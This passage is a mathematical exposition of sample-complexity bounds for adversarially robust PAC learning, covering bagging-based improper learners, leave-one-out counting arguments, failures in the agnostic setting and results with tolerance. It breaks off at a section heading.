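$$\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon} + \frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta .$$

This bound can be exponential in $d$ because $d^*$ can be. In the earlier example with $d = 10$ and $d^* = 1{,}024$, the product $d\,d^*$ is 10,240. The computation is also impractical because it requires on the order of $m^d$ calls to RERM and $m^{d\,d^*}$ weights to store and update.

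Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence could become linear, and suggested bagging as one improper method to consider. In 2022 the same three researchers described a learner with optimal sample complexity for each pair of $H$ and $U$. They conjectured that the dimension governing its sample size is at most a constant times $d$. The leave-one-out bound in Montasser's 2026 paper confirmed this.

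### Averaging before the adversary chooses

Montasser's learner uses bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It draws many bootstrap samples by picking examples from the data at random with replacement, so some appear several times in a sample and others not at all. It then runs RERM on each sample and outputs the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

This works because an adversary has far less power against the average of many classifiers than against a single one. Let $\hat h_S$ be the output of RERM on a random sample $S$, and compare

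$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_S\Big[\sup_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf 1[\hat h_S(z) \ne y]\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z \in U(x)} \Pr_S[\hat h_S(z) \ne y]\Big].$$

The left side is the expected robust error of a single RERM classifier, where the adversary sees the classifier before picking $z$. The counterexample shows that this error can stay above a fixed constant for every sample size. On the right side, the adversary has to pick one $z$ to use against the classifiers from all possible samples, and this quantity always goes to zero as the sample grows.

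To prove it, Montasser fixes one perturbation $\varphi(x)$ for each input $x$ and considers only whether classifiers are right at $\varphi(x)$. This is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d$, in which RERM makes no mistakes on its own training data. For such problems, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that two classifiers trained on independent samples of size $m$ are both wrong on the same new example with expected probability at most a constant times $d/m$.

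The bound holds for every fixed $\varphi$, including the one that picks, for each $x$, the perturbation at which the largest share of RERM classifiers is wrong. This $\varphi$ is fixed because it depends on how RERM behaves over all possible samples, not on the classifier learned from any one sample. So only a fraction of order $d/m$ of examples can have a perturbation at which, say, a quarter of the RERM classifiers are wrong.

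Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that in ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers trained on separate thirds of the data has the best possible error up to a constant. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong. A robust vote generally needs more members, because an adversary who knows the three classifiers can search $U(x)$ for a point where two of them are wrong.

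### Why at most 60d left-out examples fail

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a different resampling scheme, binomial bagging, and prove their bound by elementary counting. Binomial bagging keeps each example independently with probability $1/2$. A sample $S$ of $m$ examples has $2^m$ subsets $A$. RERM produces a classifier $h_A$ from each subset, and the output is the majority vote of all these classifiers.

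In the 300-input class, a classifier that fails on ten examples of the sample can only come from subsets that omit all ten. At most one subset in 1,024 does, so each such classifier has a tiny share of the vote. No two classifiers in this class are wrong at the same perturbation. In general, many classifiers could be, and the proof has to show that they cannot outvote the rest too often.

The proof bounds the leave-one-out error on any sample of $m$ examples that some member of $H$ fits with no robust mistakes. For each example $(x_i, y_i)$, binomial bagging on the other $m-1$ examples produces a vote. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which this vote is wrong somewhere on $U(x_i)$, and for each of them let $z_i \in U(x_i)$ be a point that the vote gets wrong. The claim is that $q \le 60d$, whatever the sample size and the perturbation sets.

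The first part of the argument shows that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. For each of the $q$ failed examples $z_i$, exactly $2^{m-1}$ subsets of the full sample omit $z_i$, and the vote used the classifiers produced from these subsets. The vote was wrong at $z_i$, so at least half of these subsets, or at least $2^{m-2}$ (a quarter of all subsets), produced a classifier that is wrong there.

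Since this holds for all $q$ failed examples, the average number of points $z_i$ that $h_A$ gets wrong, over all $2^m$ subsets, is at least $q/4$. No classifier gets more than $q$ of them wrong. If $p$ is the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong on at least $q/5$ of the points, then

$$\frac q4 \le p\,q + (1-p)\,\frac q5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge \frac1{16}.$$

The next part uses the VC dimension. Call the set of points $z_i$ that a classifier gets wrong its error pattern. The $q$ points and their correct labels are fixed, so different error patterns correspond to different labellings of the same points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are at most $(eq/d)^d$ of them if $q \ge d$. (If $q < d$, the claim already holds.) At least $2^m/16$ subsets produce a pattern with $q/5$ or more errors, so some single pattern of that kind comes from at least

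$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

subsets.

The last part uses the assumption of zero robust error. Some member of $H$ fits the whole sample with no robust mistakes, so RERM makes no robust mistakes on any subset it is trained on. If $A$ contains example $i$, then $h_A$ does not misclassify any point in $U(x_i)$, including $z_i$. A subset can therefore produce the common pattern only if it omits every example whose $z_i$ is in the pattern. There are at least $q/5$ such examples, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets omit them all. When $R^*$ is positive, RERM may fail on examples it was trained on, so this step no longer works.

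Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

At $q = 60d$, the left side is $4{,}096^d$ and the right side is about $16 \cdot 163^d$, so the inequality fails for every $d \ge 1$. For larger $q$ the left side grows faster than the right, so $q$ must be below $60d$. If $d = 0$, the class has only one classifier, which fits the sample, and $q = 0$. The constant 60 is not tight, since the same inequality already fails at $q = 33d$ when $d \ge 36$.

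Hanneke and Shaeiri also sketch an information-theoretic proof, which makes the result less surprising. Whenever $h_A$ is wrong at $z_i$, the $i$th example's coin must have come up tails. The error pattern therefore gives an amount of information about the coin tosses proportional to $q$. But there are at most $(eq/d)^d$ patterns, so the pattern can carry at most $d\log_2(eq/d)$ bits, and $q$ cannot be much larger than $d$.

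The number of perturbations doesn't affect the calculation, because the argument picks one point per failed example and ignores the rest of $U(x_i)$. It can do this because leave-one-out error concerns one vote and one left-out example at a time. The 2019 analysis had to use examples from the sample to describe a whole collection of voters, which is why $d^*$ appeared in its sample bound. When the adversary can't change anything, so that $U(x) = \{x\}$, the same counting gives a short proof of the optimal bound for ordinary learning, which Hanneke first obtained in 2016.

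### From an average to a high-probability guarantee

A new example is statistically no different from one the learner has left out, so the expected robust error of binomial bagging is at most $60d/(m+1)$. PAC learning requires the error to be small with probability at least $1-\delta$, not just on average.

In general, a small leave-one-out error does not guarantee the optimal high-probability bound. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) constructs a version of a classic learner that has an excellent leave-one-out error but fails to meet that bound. Markov's inequality gives a weaker guarantee that requires many examples. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it would take about 1.2 million, and the number would grow in proportion to $1/\delta$.

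*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for ordinary learning that needs fewer examples, and both 2026 papers use it. For each $t$ from $m/4$ to $m-1$, the learner trains a classifier $f_t$ on the first $t$ examples. The proof uses the number of times $f_t$ fails on example $t+1$.

This count is small with high probability. Suppose we know which $t+1$ examples came first, but not their order. Each is equally likely to be last, so $f_t$ fails on the last one with probability at most $60d/(t+1)$. Knowing the outcomes of later tests does not change this, because the later classifiers depend on the first $t+1$ examples only as a set. The expected number of failures, summed over $t$ from $m/4$ on, is therefore at most about $60d\ln 4$, or $83d$, however large $m$ is. If the sum started at $t = 1$, it would grow like $d\log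 m$, which is why Aden-Ali and colleagues leave out the early classifiers.

The count also says how good the classifiers are. Example $t+1$ is independent of the first $t$, so the probability that $f_t$ fails on it is exactly the robust error of $f_t$. Standard concentration inequalities for such sequences, called martingale bounds, show that the sum of the robust errors is unlikely to be much larger than the number of failures. The robust loss causes no complications here, since the inequalities only require a loss between 0 and 1. With Aden-Ali and colleagues' constants, the average robust error of the classifiers $f_t$ is at most

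$$4.82\left(\frac{60d}{m} + \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac2\delta\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's final classifier is the majority vote of all the $f_t$. If the vote is wrong at some perturbation of an example, at least half of the $f_t$ are wrong at that perturbation. The robust error of the vote is therefore at most twice the average robust error of the $f_t$, and a sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ is enough.

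With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, these constants give about 117,000 examples. If $d^* = 1{,}024$ and we ignore constants by assuming that $d\,d^* = 10{,}240$ examples are enough to describe the 2019 vote, the compression formula gives about 3.1 million. The constants in the 2026 bound are still too large for 117,000 to be a practical guide, but that figure is the same for every class with $d = 10$, however large $d^*$ is.

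### Calls to RERM

For 100 examples, the exact vote of binomial bagging has about $10^{30}$ members. A random selection of them can replace the full vote for the same reason that sparsification worked in 2019. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that, for each $t$, drawing on the order of $d^* + \log(m/\delta)$ subsets is enough to keep the sampled share of votes for each label within 1/4 of the exact share at every point.

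An error of 1/4 could reverse a close vote. The analysis therefore also counts a left-out example as a failure if at least a quarter of the classifiers are wrong at one of its perturbations. The counting argument still gives a number of order $d$, with a larger constant.

Montasser's learner makes on the order of $d^* + \log(1/\delta)$ calls to RERM, where $d^*$ is the dual dimension, compared with about $m^d$ for the 2019 learner. For each voter, it picks $t$ at random between $m/4$ and $m-1$ and draws a bootstrap sample of size $t$ from the first $t$ examples. The calls do not depend on each other and can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the one before it. The dual dimension affects the amount of computation but no longer the number of examples. Montasser also proved that some classes require at least $d^*$ calls.

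Both guarantees assume that RERM reaches zero robust error on every subsample, so they do not apply to an adversarially trained network that still makes robust mistakes on its training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks in this way to see whether this improves robustness on new data, but they report no experiments.

### When a single member of the class can replace the vote

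For some classes, a proper learner can use the same argument. Given a finite collection of classifiers from $H$, we want one member of $H$ that agrees with their majority vote. Agreement everywhere may be impossible, so we require it only at points where fewer than $1/k$ of the classifiers differ from the majority. The projection number $k_p$ is the smallest $k \ge 2$ for which such a member exists for every finite collection.

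Thresholds have $k_p = 2$, because the middle threshold agrees with the vote wherever there is a clear majority. For intervals, $k = 2$ is not enough, because a majority vote of intervals can have a gap. If we add the empty interval to the class, $k_p = 3$. When more than two thirds of the intervals contain one point and more than two thirds contain another, more than a third contain both, and therefore everything in between. No point between the two can have more than two thirds of the votes for label 0, so one interval can cover the whole stretch.

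Hanneke and Shaeiri replace each binomial-bagging vote with such a member of $H$. If this member is wrong at $z_i$, at least a share $1/k_p$ of the voters is wrong there, and the counting argument works with $1/k_p$ in place of 1/2. In place of the final vote over the $f_t$, the learner tests some of them on fresh data and keeps the best. The required number of examples is of order

$$\frac{k_p\, d\log k_p + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

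$k_p$ is infinite for the class on which every proper learner fails. At any point, at most one classifier in each of the class's groups disagrees with the group's majority vote. The groups grow without limit, so the fraction that disagrees can be as small as we like. But every classifier in the class disagrees with that majority vote at some point.

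## Which steps fail when the best robust error is positive

When $R^* = 0$, some classifier in $H$ fits the whole sample without a robust mistake, so it also fits every subset and every reweighting of that sample. The realisable proofs use this fact in several steps, each of which can fail when $R^*$ is positive. Small examples show how, and several of them use the same two points, 0.4 with label 0 and 0.6 with label 1, at radius 0.15. The perturbation sets of these points overlap on $[0.45, 0.55]$, so every classifier makes a robust mistake on at least one of them. We call these points the conflicting pair.

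### Boosting runs out of usable classifiers

For every weighting of the sample, boosting needs a classifier with weighted robust error of at most 1/3. If the weighting puts 1/2 on each point of the conflicting pair, no such classifier exists, because every function has weighted robust error of at least 1/2.

Boosting can produce a weighting like this on its own, even when conflicts are very rare. Suppose a sample has 1,000 examples and the conflicting pair is the only obstacle, so the best classifiers fail on one example in 1,000. Montasser and colleagues run a version of boosting on the robust loss that multiplies an example's weight by $e^{-1/4} \approx 0.78$, before rescaling, whenever the current classifier is robustly correct on it. The weights of the other 998 examples shrink in every round, but at least one of the pair's weights does not. Even if the learner always fails on the lighter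 of the two, after 56 rounds the pair has 69% of the total weight, split equally. Every classifier then has weighted error of at least 34%, and boosting cannot continue.

A different boosting rule would not help. Boosting is meant to produce a majority vote that is correct at every perturbation of every example, but 0.5 is a perturbation of both an example labelled 0 and an example labelled 1, so no vote can be correct there for both.

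A positive $R^*$ does not always stop boosting, though, because it can come from the class alone. Suppose the points 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely and have labels 1, 0 and 1, the radius is 0.05, and $H$ is the class of intervals. No interval fits all three points, so $R^* = 1/3$. But $[0, 0.2]$, $[0.8, 1]$ and $[0, 1]$ each fail on a different point, so for any weights one of them has weighted error of at most 1/3. Their majority vote is robustly correct on all three points. With five points and labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, every interval fails on at least two points, so its error under equal weights is at least 2/5, which is above the required 1/3.

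### A perturbed point can need two labels

The 2019 learner inflates the sample by replacing each example with all its perturbations. If a point lies in several perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues give it the label of the first example in the sample whose set contains it. When some classifier has zero robust error on the sample, the order of the examples doesn't affect these labels, because examples whose perturbation sets share a point must have the same label.

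For the conflicting pair, the labels in the inflated sample depend on which point comes first. If 0.6 comes first, all of $[0.45, 0.75]$ gets label 1 and the rest of the inflated sample, from 0.25 up to 0.45, gets label 0. The threshold at 0.45 makes no mistakes on this inflated sample, but it fails on 0.4 under attack. So zero ordinary error on the inflated sample no longer implies zero robust error on the original. Keeping both labels for the points in the overlap doesn't help, because every classifier then mislabels one copy of each.

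Inflation also distorts the number of mistakes even when no perturbation sets overlap. Suppose each example has 100 perturbations. Classifier $f$ gets all 100 perturbations of one example wrong, and classifier $g$ gets one perturbation wrong for each of ten examples. On the inflated sample, $f$ makes 100 mistakes and $g$ makes ten, so minimising ordinary error selects $g$. But $g$ has the higher robust error, because it fails on ten of the original examples and $f$ fails on only one. This doesn't matter in the realisable setting, because the learner looks for a classifier with no mistakes on the inflated sample, and such a classifier also has zero robust error on the original sample.

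The optimal learner in *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) fails completely when the training sample contains a conflicting pair. To label a test input $z$, the learner lists the original examples that an adversary could have turned into $z$, and keeps an example only if some classifier in $H$ can robustly fit it together with the training sample. If examples with both labels remain, a rule computed in advance chooses between them. But no classifier in $H$ can robustly fit a sample that contains a conflicting pair, so no examples remain for any $z$, and the learner returns its default label, 1, for every input, regardless of the rest of the data. For the agnostic setting, the paper therefore uses a reduction that first removes examples.

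### Classifiers can be wrong on their own training examples

The counting argument for binomial bagging assumes that RERM is robustly correct on every example it was trained on. Label noise can violate this assumption even without an adversary. Suppose a sample consists of 1,000 copies of one input, 600 with label 1 and 400 with label 0, and $H$ contains only the two constant classifiers, so $d = 1$. On nearly every subset, RERM returns the constant 1. Leaving out one example does not change this, so the vote fails on all 400 examples with label 0. The realisable bound would allow at most $60d = 60$ failures.

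The 400 failures form a single error pattern. In the realisable proof, a subset can produce this pattern only if it omits all 400 examples, and only one subset in $2^{400}$ does. Here almost every subset produces it, and a typical one contains about 200 of the 400 examples. RERM returns this constant despite those mistakes because the other constant would make more.

The vote does as well as the best classifier in $H$, which also makes 400 mistakes. So an agnostic leave-one-out bound has to include the best classifier's mistakes on the sample and can limit only the number of additional mistakes. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a bound of this form for their agnostic learner.

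Montasser's proof has the same problem. It relies on a theorem about learners that make no mistakes on their training data, and RERM is no longer such a learner when the best robust error is positive.

### Rounding can add a large error

At each point, a vote is the share of voters that output 1. The realisable learners round this share at 1/2 to get a label. Rounding can add a large error even when the votes are as good as the best classifier.

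Let $H$ consist of five classifiers, and suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs, all with label 1. All five classifiers are robustly correct on ten of the inputs. Each of the other ten inputs corresponds to a different one of the ten ways to choose three of the five classifiers. The three chosen classifiers all misclassify the same perturbation of that input, and the other two classify every perturbation of it correctly. Each classifier belongs to six of the ten groups of three, so its robust error is 6/20, and $R^* = 0.30$.

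Bagging on a sample that contains every input equally often gives each classifier roughly a fifth of the votes. If each gets exactly a fifth, then at the worst perturbation 60% of the votes are wrong for ten of the inputs and none are wrong for the rest. The average share of wrong votes is 0.30, which equals $R^*$. Rounding turns each 60% into a full mistake, so the majority vote has a robust error of 0.50, which is higher than that of any single classifier in the vote.

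The votes still contain enough information for a good classifier. If the learner answered 1 whenever at least 35% of the voters do, its robust error here would be 0. So for the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri choose the cut-off from data.

With more voters, rounding can nearly double the average share of wrong votes, but never more than double it, because the majority is wrong only where at least half the voters are. In the realisable setting, the average share goes to zero as the sample grows, so doubling it increases the number of examples needed by only a constant factor. If $R^* = 0.30$, doubling gives a guarantee of about 0.60, and more data does not improve it. In outline, Montasser's leave-one-out argument contains this factor of 2 and another of $e \approx 2.7$, which comes from comparing bootstrap samples that may contain an example with those that do not. Together they would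 turn 0.30 into a bound above 1.

Ordinary learning has the same difficulty. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, point out that some earlier guarantees multiply the best error by a factor above one. This factor is harmless only if the best error is at most of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/m$, because the added error is then no larger than the error that remains even in the realisable setting. With $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $m = 10{,}000$ examples, that expression is about 0.15%.

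### The learner has to estimate error rates

If $R^* = 0$, a learner can discard a classifier after a single robust mistake, and it can stop as soon as it finds a vote of classifiers that makes no robust mistakes on the sample. When $R^*$ is positive, even the best classifier makes robust mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates, which it can only estimate from a finite sample.

The change is visible in the compression bound. In the realisable proof, a classifier with robust error above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $m-k$ fresh examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon(m-k)}$. For the agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues replace this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. The probability that a classifier's error rate on those examples is more than $\varepsilon$ below its true value is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2(m-k)}$. The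 possible gap between the observed and the true error therefore becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{2(m-k)}} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{k \ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

To make the first expression equal to $\varepsilon$, $m$ has to grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. For the second, $1/\varepsilon$ is enough.

The conflicting pair shows that a better inequality could not avoid this. Suppose one of the two points has probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and the other $1/2 - \varepsilon$, and the learner does not know which is which. The labels have no noise. Every classifier must label 0.5, and it fails on 0.6 if that label is 0 and on 0.4 if it is 1. The best choice is to fail on the rarer point, so $R^* = 1/2 - \varepsilon$. The wrong choice has a robust error of at least $1/2 + \varepsilon$, which exceeds $R^*$ by at least $2\varepsilon$. A learner with accuracy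 $\varepsilon$ must therefore find out which point is more common, which is the same problem as determining which side a slightly unfair coin favours.

Since the two possibilities are mirror images, the best rule is to trust whichever point occurs more often in the sample. The expected count of the more common point is $m/2 + \varepsilon m$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt m/2$. The rule goes wrong if the count drops below $m/2$, which is $2\varepsilon\sqrt m$ standard deviations below its expected value. By the normal approximation, being right 99% of the time requires $2\varepsilon\sqrt m \ge 2.33$, or

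$$m \ge \frac{1.36}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is about 540 examples for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 13,600 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The difference the learner must detect grows like $m$ and the random variation grows like $\sqrt m$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many examples.

In a comparable realisable problem, one input has probability $2\varepsilon$ and a fixed but unknown label, and the learner knows all the other labels. A wrong guess again adds $2\varepsilon$ to the error, but seeing the input once is enough to learn its label. The chance of missing it in $m$ draws is $(1-2\varepsilon)^m$, which falls below 1% after 44 examples for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and after 228 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Halving $\varepsilon$ only roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

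The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension $d$. If $H$ shatters $d$ equally likely inputs, the label of each input can be a separate, slightly biased coin. Each coin needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the total is of order $d/\varepsilon^2$, even without an adversary. The optimal number for ordinary agnostic learning is of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) proves that the same order is enough when classifiers may be undefined on some inputs.

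An adversary can create a coin problem even when ordinary learning has none. The threshold at 0.5 has ordinary error 0 on the conflicting pair, however common each point is, and a learner can find it after seeing each point once. The adversary does not make the worst case over all distributions harder, because ordinary learning with noisy labels is already just as hard. For small positive values of $R^*$, the required number of examples lies between the realisable and agnostic rates.

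### What stays the same

Several steps of the realisable proofs never use $R^* = 0$, including the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the step from left-out examples to new ones, and the martingale bounds. A random selection of voters can still replace the full vote, because that argument does not involve the labels.

A finite VC dimension is still enough for learning, as Montasser and colleagues proved for both settings in 2019. Their 2022 paper implies more generally that, for any given choice of perturbation sets, a class is learnable in the agnostic setting exactly when it is learnable in the realisable one, even if $d$ is infinite. For example, let $H$ contain every function on an infinite set, and let the adversary replace any input with any other. Only constant classifiers can be robustly correct on any example. If $R^* = 0$, all examples have the same label, and the learner needs only one example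 to find it. If both labels occur, the learner has to find the more common one, which is the coin problem again. The class is learnable either way, but at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 99% confidence the number of examples needed rises from one to about 13,600.

Improper learning is already needed when $R^* = 0$. For some class with $d = 1$, every proper learner fails on at least one distribution with $R^* = 0$, and an agnostic learner must succeed on these distributions too.

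## Classes for which robust empirical risk minimisation is enough

Proper learners fail on classes like the 300-input one because the classifiers' robust mistakes can form too many patterns. Many other classes allow far fewer patterns, and RERM is a good agnostic learner for them without a vote or any assumption about $R^*$.

### Uniform convergence

The robust loss of a classifier assigns 0 or 1 to each labelled example. The robust losses of the members of $H$ form a class with its own VC dimension, $d_U$, which is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which members of $H$ produce every pattern of robust mistakes. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, call it the adversarial VC dimension. On the inputs of the 300-input class, $d_U$ is 100, although $d$ is 1.

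Let $\hat R_U(h)$ be the share of training examples on which $h$ makes a robust mistake. If $d_U$ is finite, a sample of order $(d_U + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\hat R_U(h)$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $R_U(h)$ for every $h$ in $H$ at once. This property is called uniform convergence. It has to hold for all classifiers at once because RERM chooses its classifier after seeing the sample. In the 300-input class, the training error of any classifier fixed in advance is a good estimate of its true error, but RERM can pick a classifier for which the estimate is bad on that sample.

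Let $h^*$ be the best classifier in $H$, or one arbitrarily close to the best if no member attains $R^*$. Then

$$R_U(\hat h) \;\le\; \hat R_U(\hat h) + \frac\varepsilon2 \;\le\; \hat R_U(h^*) + \frac\varepsilon2 \;\le\; R_U(h^*) + \varepsilon.$$

The first and third inequalities follow from uniform convergence. The second holds because RERM makes no more robust mistakes on the sample than any other member of $H$. No step assumes that a classifier has zero robust error, so the result is a full agnostic guarantee. The argument covers every classifier that RERM might return, so it doesn't matter how ties are broken. Cullina and colleagues state the sample bound with an extra logarithmic factor and note that a finer argument can improve the bound.

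Thresholds are a simple example, with $d_U = 1$ when the adversary can move an input by at most $r$. If two examples both have label 1, any threshold that fails on the right one also fails on the left one, so no threshold fails only on the right one. For two examples with label 0, the same argument holds with left and right swapped. If the labels differ, some threshold is robustly right on both examples only when the perturbation set of the label-0 example lies entirely to the left of the other, and in that case no threshold fails on both. Every pair of examples is therefore missing at least one of the four patterns of success and failure. It follows that RERM over thresholds learns any distribution on the line, including those with conflicting pairs.

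### Halfspaces

Halfspaces in $p$ dimensions have $d = p + 1$. Cullina and colleagues proved that $d_U$ is also $p+1$ when the adversary can move each input by at most $r$ in some norm, such as straight-line distance or the largest change in any coordinate.

To see why it cannot be larger, let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let a halfspace label $x$ by the sign of $a \cdot x - b$. We scale $a$ and $b$ so that $|a\cdot x - b|$ is the distance from $x$ to the boundary. The signed distance $s_i = y_i(a\cdot x_i - b)$ is positive if the halfspace labels $x_i$ correctly, and the halfspace is robustly correct at $x_i$ if $s_i > r$.

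For $N$ examples, the list $(s_1, \dots, s_N)$ depends linearly on the $p+1$ numbers in $a$ and $b$, so all such lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most $p+1$. If $N > p+1$, some nonzero list $w$ is perpendicular to that subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries add up to at least 0. Suppose some halfspace is robustly correct on exactly the examples with $w_i > 0$. Then $s_i - r$ is positive where $w_i > 0$ and at most 0 elsewhere, so $\sum_i w_i(s_i - r) > 0$. But $\sum_i w_i s_i = 0$, so this sum equals $-r\sum_i w_i$, which is at most 0. So no halfspace can produce this pattern, and the $N$ examples are not shattered.

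If the adversary can change some features without limit, $d_U$ falls below $d$. With ten features, $d$ is 11, but an adversary with full control over three of them reduces $d_U$ to 8, because any halfspace that uses any of those three fails on every example. The learner then needs fewer examples to find the best halfspace, although that halfspace may be much worse than the best one without an adversary.

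The dimension can also go up. Cullina and colleagues use a class on the points with whole-number coordinates, in which each classifier gives label 1 to a single point and 0 to the rest, so $d = 1$. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1. In the plane, take the examples $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both with label 0. The classifier that gives label 1 to $(0,1)$ fails only on the first example, the one for $(1,0)$ only on the second, the one for $(0,0)$ on both, and the one for $(1,1)$ on neither. The same construction in $p$ dimensions shatters $p$ examples. RERM still learns this class for any fixed $p$, but the bound from uniform convergence grows with $p$. The improper learners of 2026 need a number of examples that depends only on $d$, which is 1 here.

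### At most k perturbations per input

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, study an adversary with at most $k$ possible perturbations of each input. In this case $d_U$ is at most of order $d \log k$ for every class, which follows from the Sauer–Shelah lemma. $N$ examples have at most $kN$ perturbations between them, and $H$ can label these in at most $(ekN/d)^d$ ways. The labels determine the robust mistakes, so shattering the $N$ examples requires

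$$2^N \le \left(\frac{ekN}{d}\right)^d.$$

With $d = 10$, this limits $N$ to 153 for $k = 1{,}000$ and to 260 for $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, so a thousandfold increase in the number of perturbations less than doubles the limit. Up to further logarithms, RERM needs on the order of $d\log k/\varepsilon^2$ examples in the agnostic setting and $d\log k/\varepsilon$ in the realisable one. An earlier bound from 2018 grew roughly in proportion to $k$.

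Strictly speaking, every attack on a digital image falls under this result. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An adversary who can change each value by up to 8 has at most 17 choices per value, so $k \le 17^{3072}$ and $\log_2 k$ is about 12,600. RERM therefore learns any class of finite VC dimension on such images given enough data, but the bound on the sample size is thousands of times larger than for ordinary learning.

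A better analysis of RERM could not remove $\log k$ for every class. In the 300-input class, each input needs a separate perturbation for each classifier that fails on it, so $k$ is about $2^{270}$, and a proper learner with 100 examples fails. With $3m$ inputs, $\log_2 k$ is about $2.75m$, and $m$ examples are not enough. So for some classes with $d = 1$, the number of examples a proper learner needs grows in proportion to $\log k$.

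### Competing with the best classifier under a stronger adversary

Before 2026, the best sample bounds for general perturbation sets could be exponential in $d$. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, avoided this by making the learner's task easier. The adversary still picks a perturbation from $U(x)$, but the learner competes with the best classifier under a larger perturbation set $V(x)$:

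$$R_U(\hat h) \le \inf_{h\in H} R_V(h) + \varepsilon.$$

Usually $U(x)$ is a ball of radius $r$ and $V(x)$ is a ball of radius $(1+\gamma)r$, where $\gamma$ is the tolerance. The motivation is that people who choose a radius rarely care about its exact value. The 2022 learner covers the agnostic case, and its sample size is roughly linear in $d$ and in a measure of the input space's dimension. But it is improper and relies on sample compression, much like the 2019 learner.

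Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, replaced it with a much simpler learner. In the realisable case, which here means that the best robust error under $V$ is 0, the learner runs RERM once with the larger sets $V(x)$. It then labels a test input $z$ with the resulting classifier's majority label in the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$.

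Their main agnostic learner uses a grid so fine that every point of the input space is within $\gamma r$ of a grid point. It runs RERM against an adversary who can only use the grid points in $V(x)$, which gives a classifier $\hat h$. The final classifier $g$ labels each input as $\hat h$ labels the nearest grid point. If $R_{\text{grid}}$ is the robust error against the grid adversary and $h^*$ is the best classifier under $V$, then with high probability

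$$R_U(g) \;\le\; R_{\text{grid}}(\hat h) \;\le\; R_{\text{grid}}(h^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; R_V(h^*) + \varepsilon.$$

For the first inequality, suppose $g$ is wrong at some $z$ in $U(x)$. Then $\hat h$ is wrong at the grid point nearest to $z$. That point is within $r + \gamma r$ of $x$, so the grid adversary can use it. The second inequality follows from uniform convergence, which holds because each $V(x)$ contains a limited number of grid points. The third holds because the grid adversary is weaker than one that can choose any point in $V(x)$.

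In $p$ dimensions, the number of grid points in $V(x)$ is exponential in $p$, but the sample bound depends only on its logarithm. The agnostic learner needs a sample of order

$$\frac{d\,p\,\big(\log(1+1/\gamma) + \log p\big) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to further logarithms.

Neither learner is quite proper, and Ashtiani and colleagues show that some improperness is unavoidable. They adapt the class on which proper learners fail so that each classifier's mistakes near an input form a sequence of points converging to that input. A ball of any radius around the input contains some of these points, so a classifier has the same robust error under $U$ and $V$, and tolerance does not help a proper learner. Taking the majority label in a small ball does help, because isolated points have no volume and so do not affect the majority.

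A proper learner can succeed if no classifier in the class makes such isolated mistakes. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, prove that RERM with the larger sets is enough under geometric conditions on the class and the perturbation sets. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove a similar theorem that explicitly covers the agnostic case. They require that a classifier that is wrong at one permitted perturbation is also wrong throughout a small ball of perturbations containing that one. A finite set of test points is then enough to detect every mistake, and the three inequalities apply to RERM's own output. Halfspaces satisfy this condition when the perturbation sets are balls.

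### When the tolerant guarantee is empty

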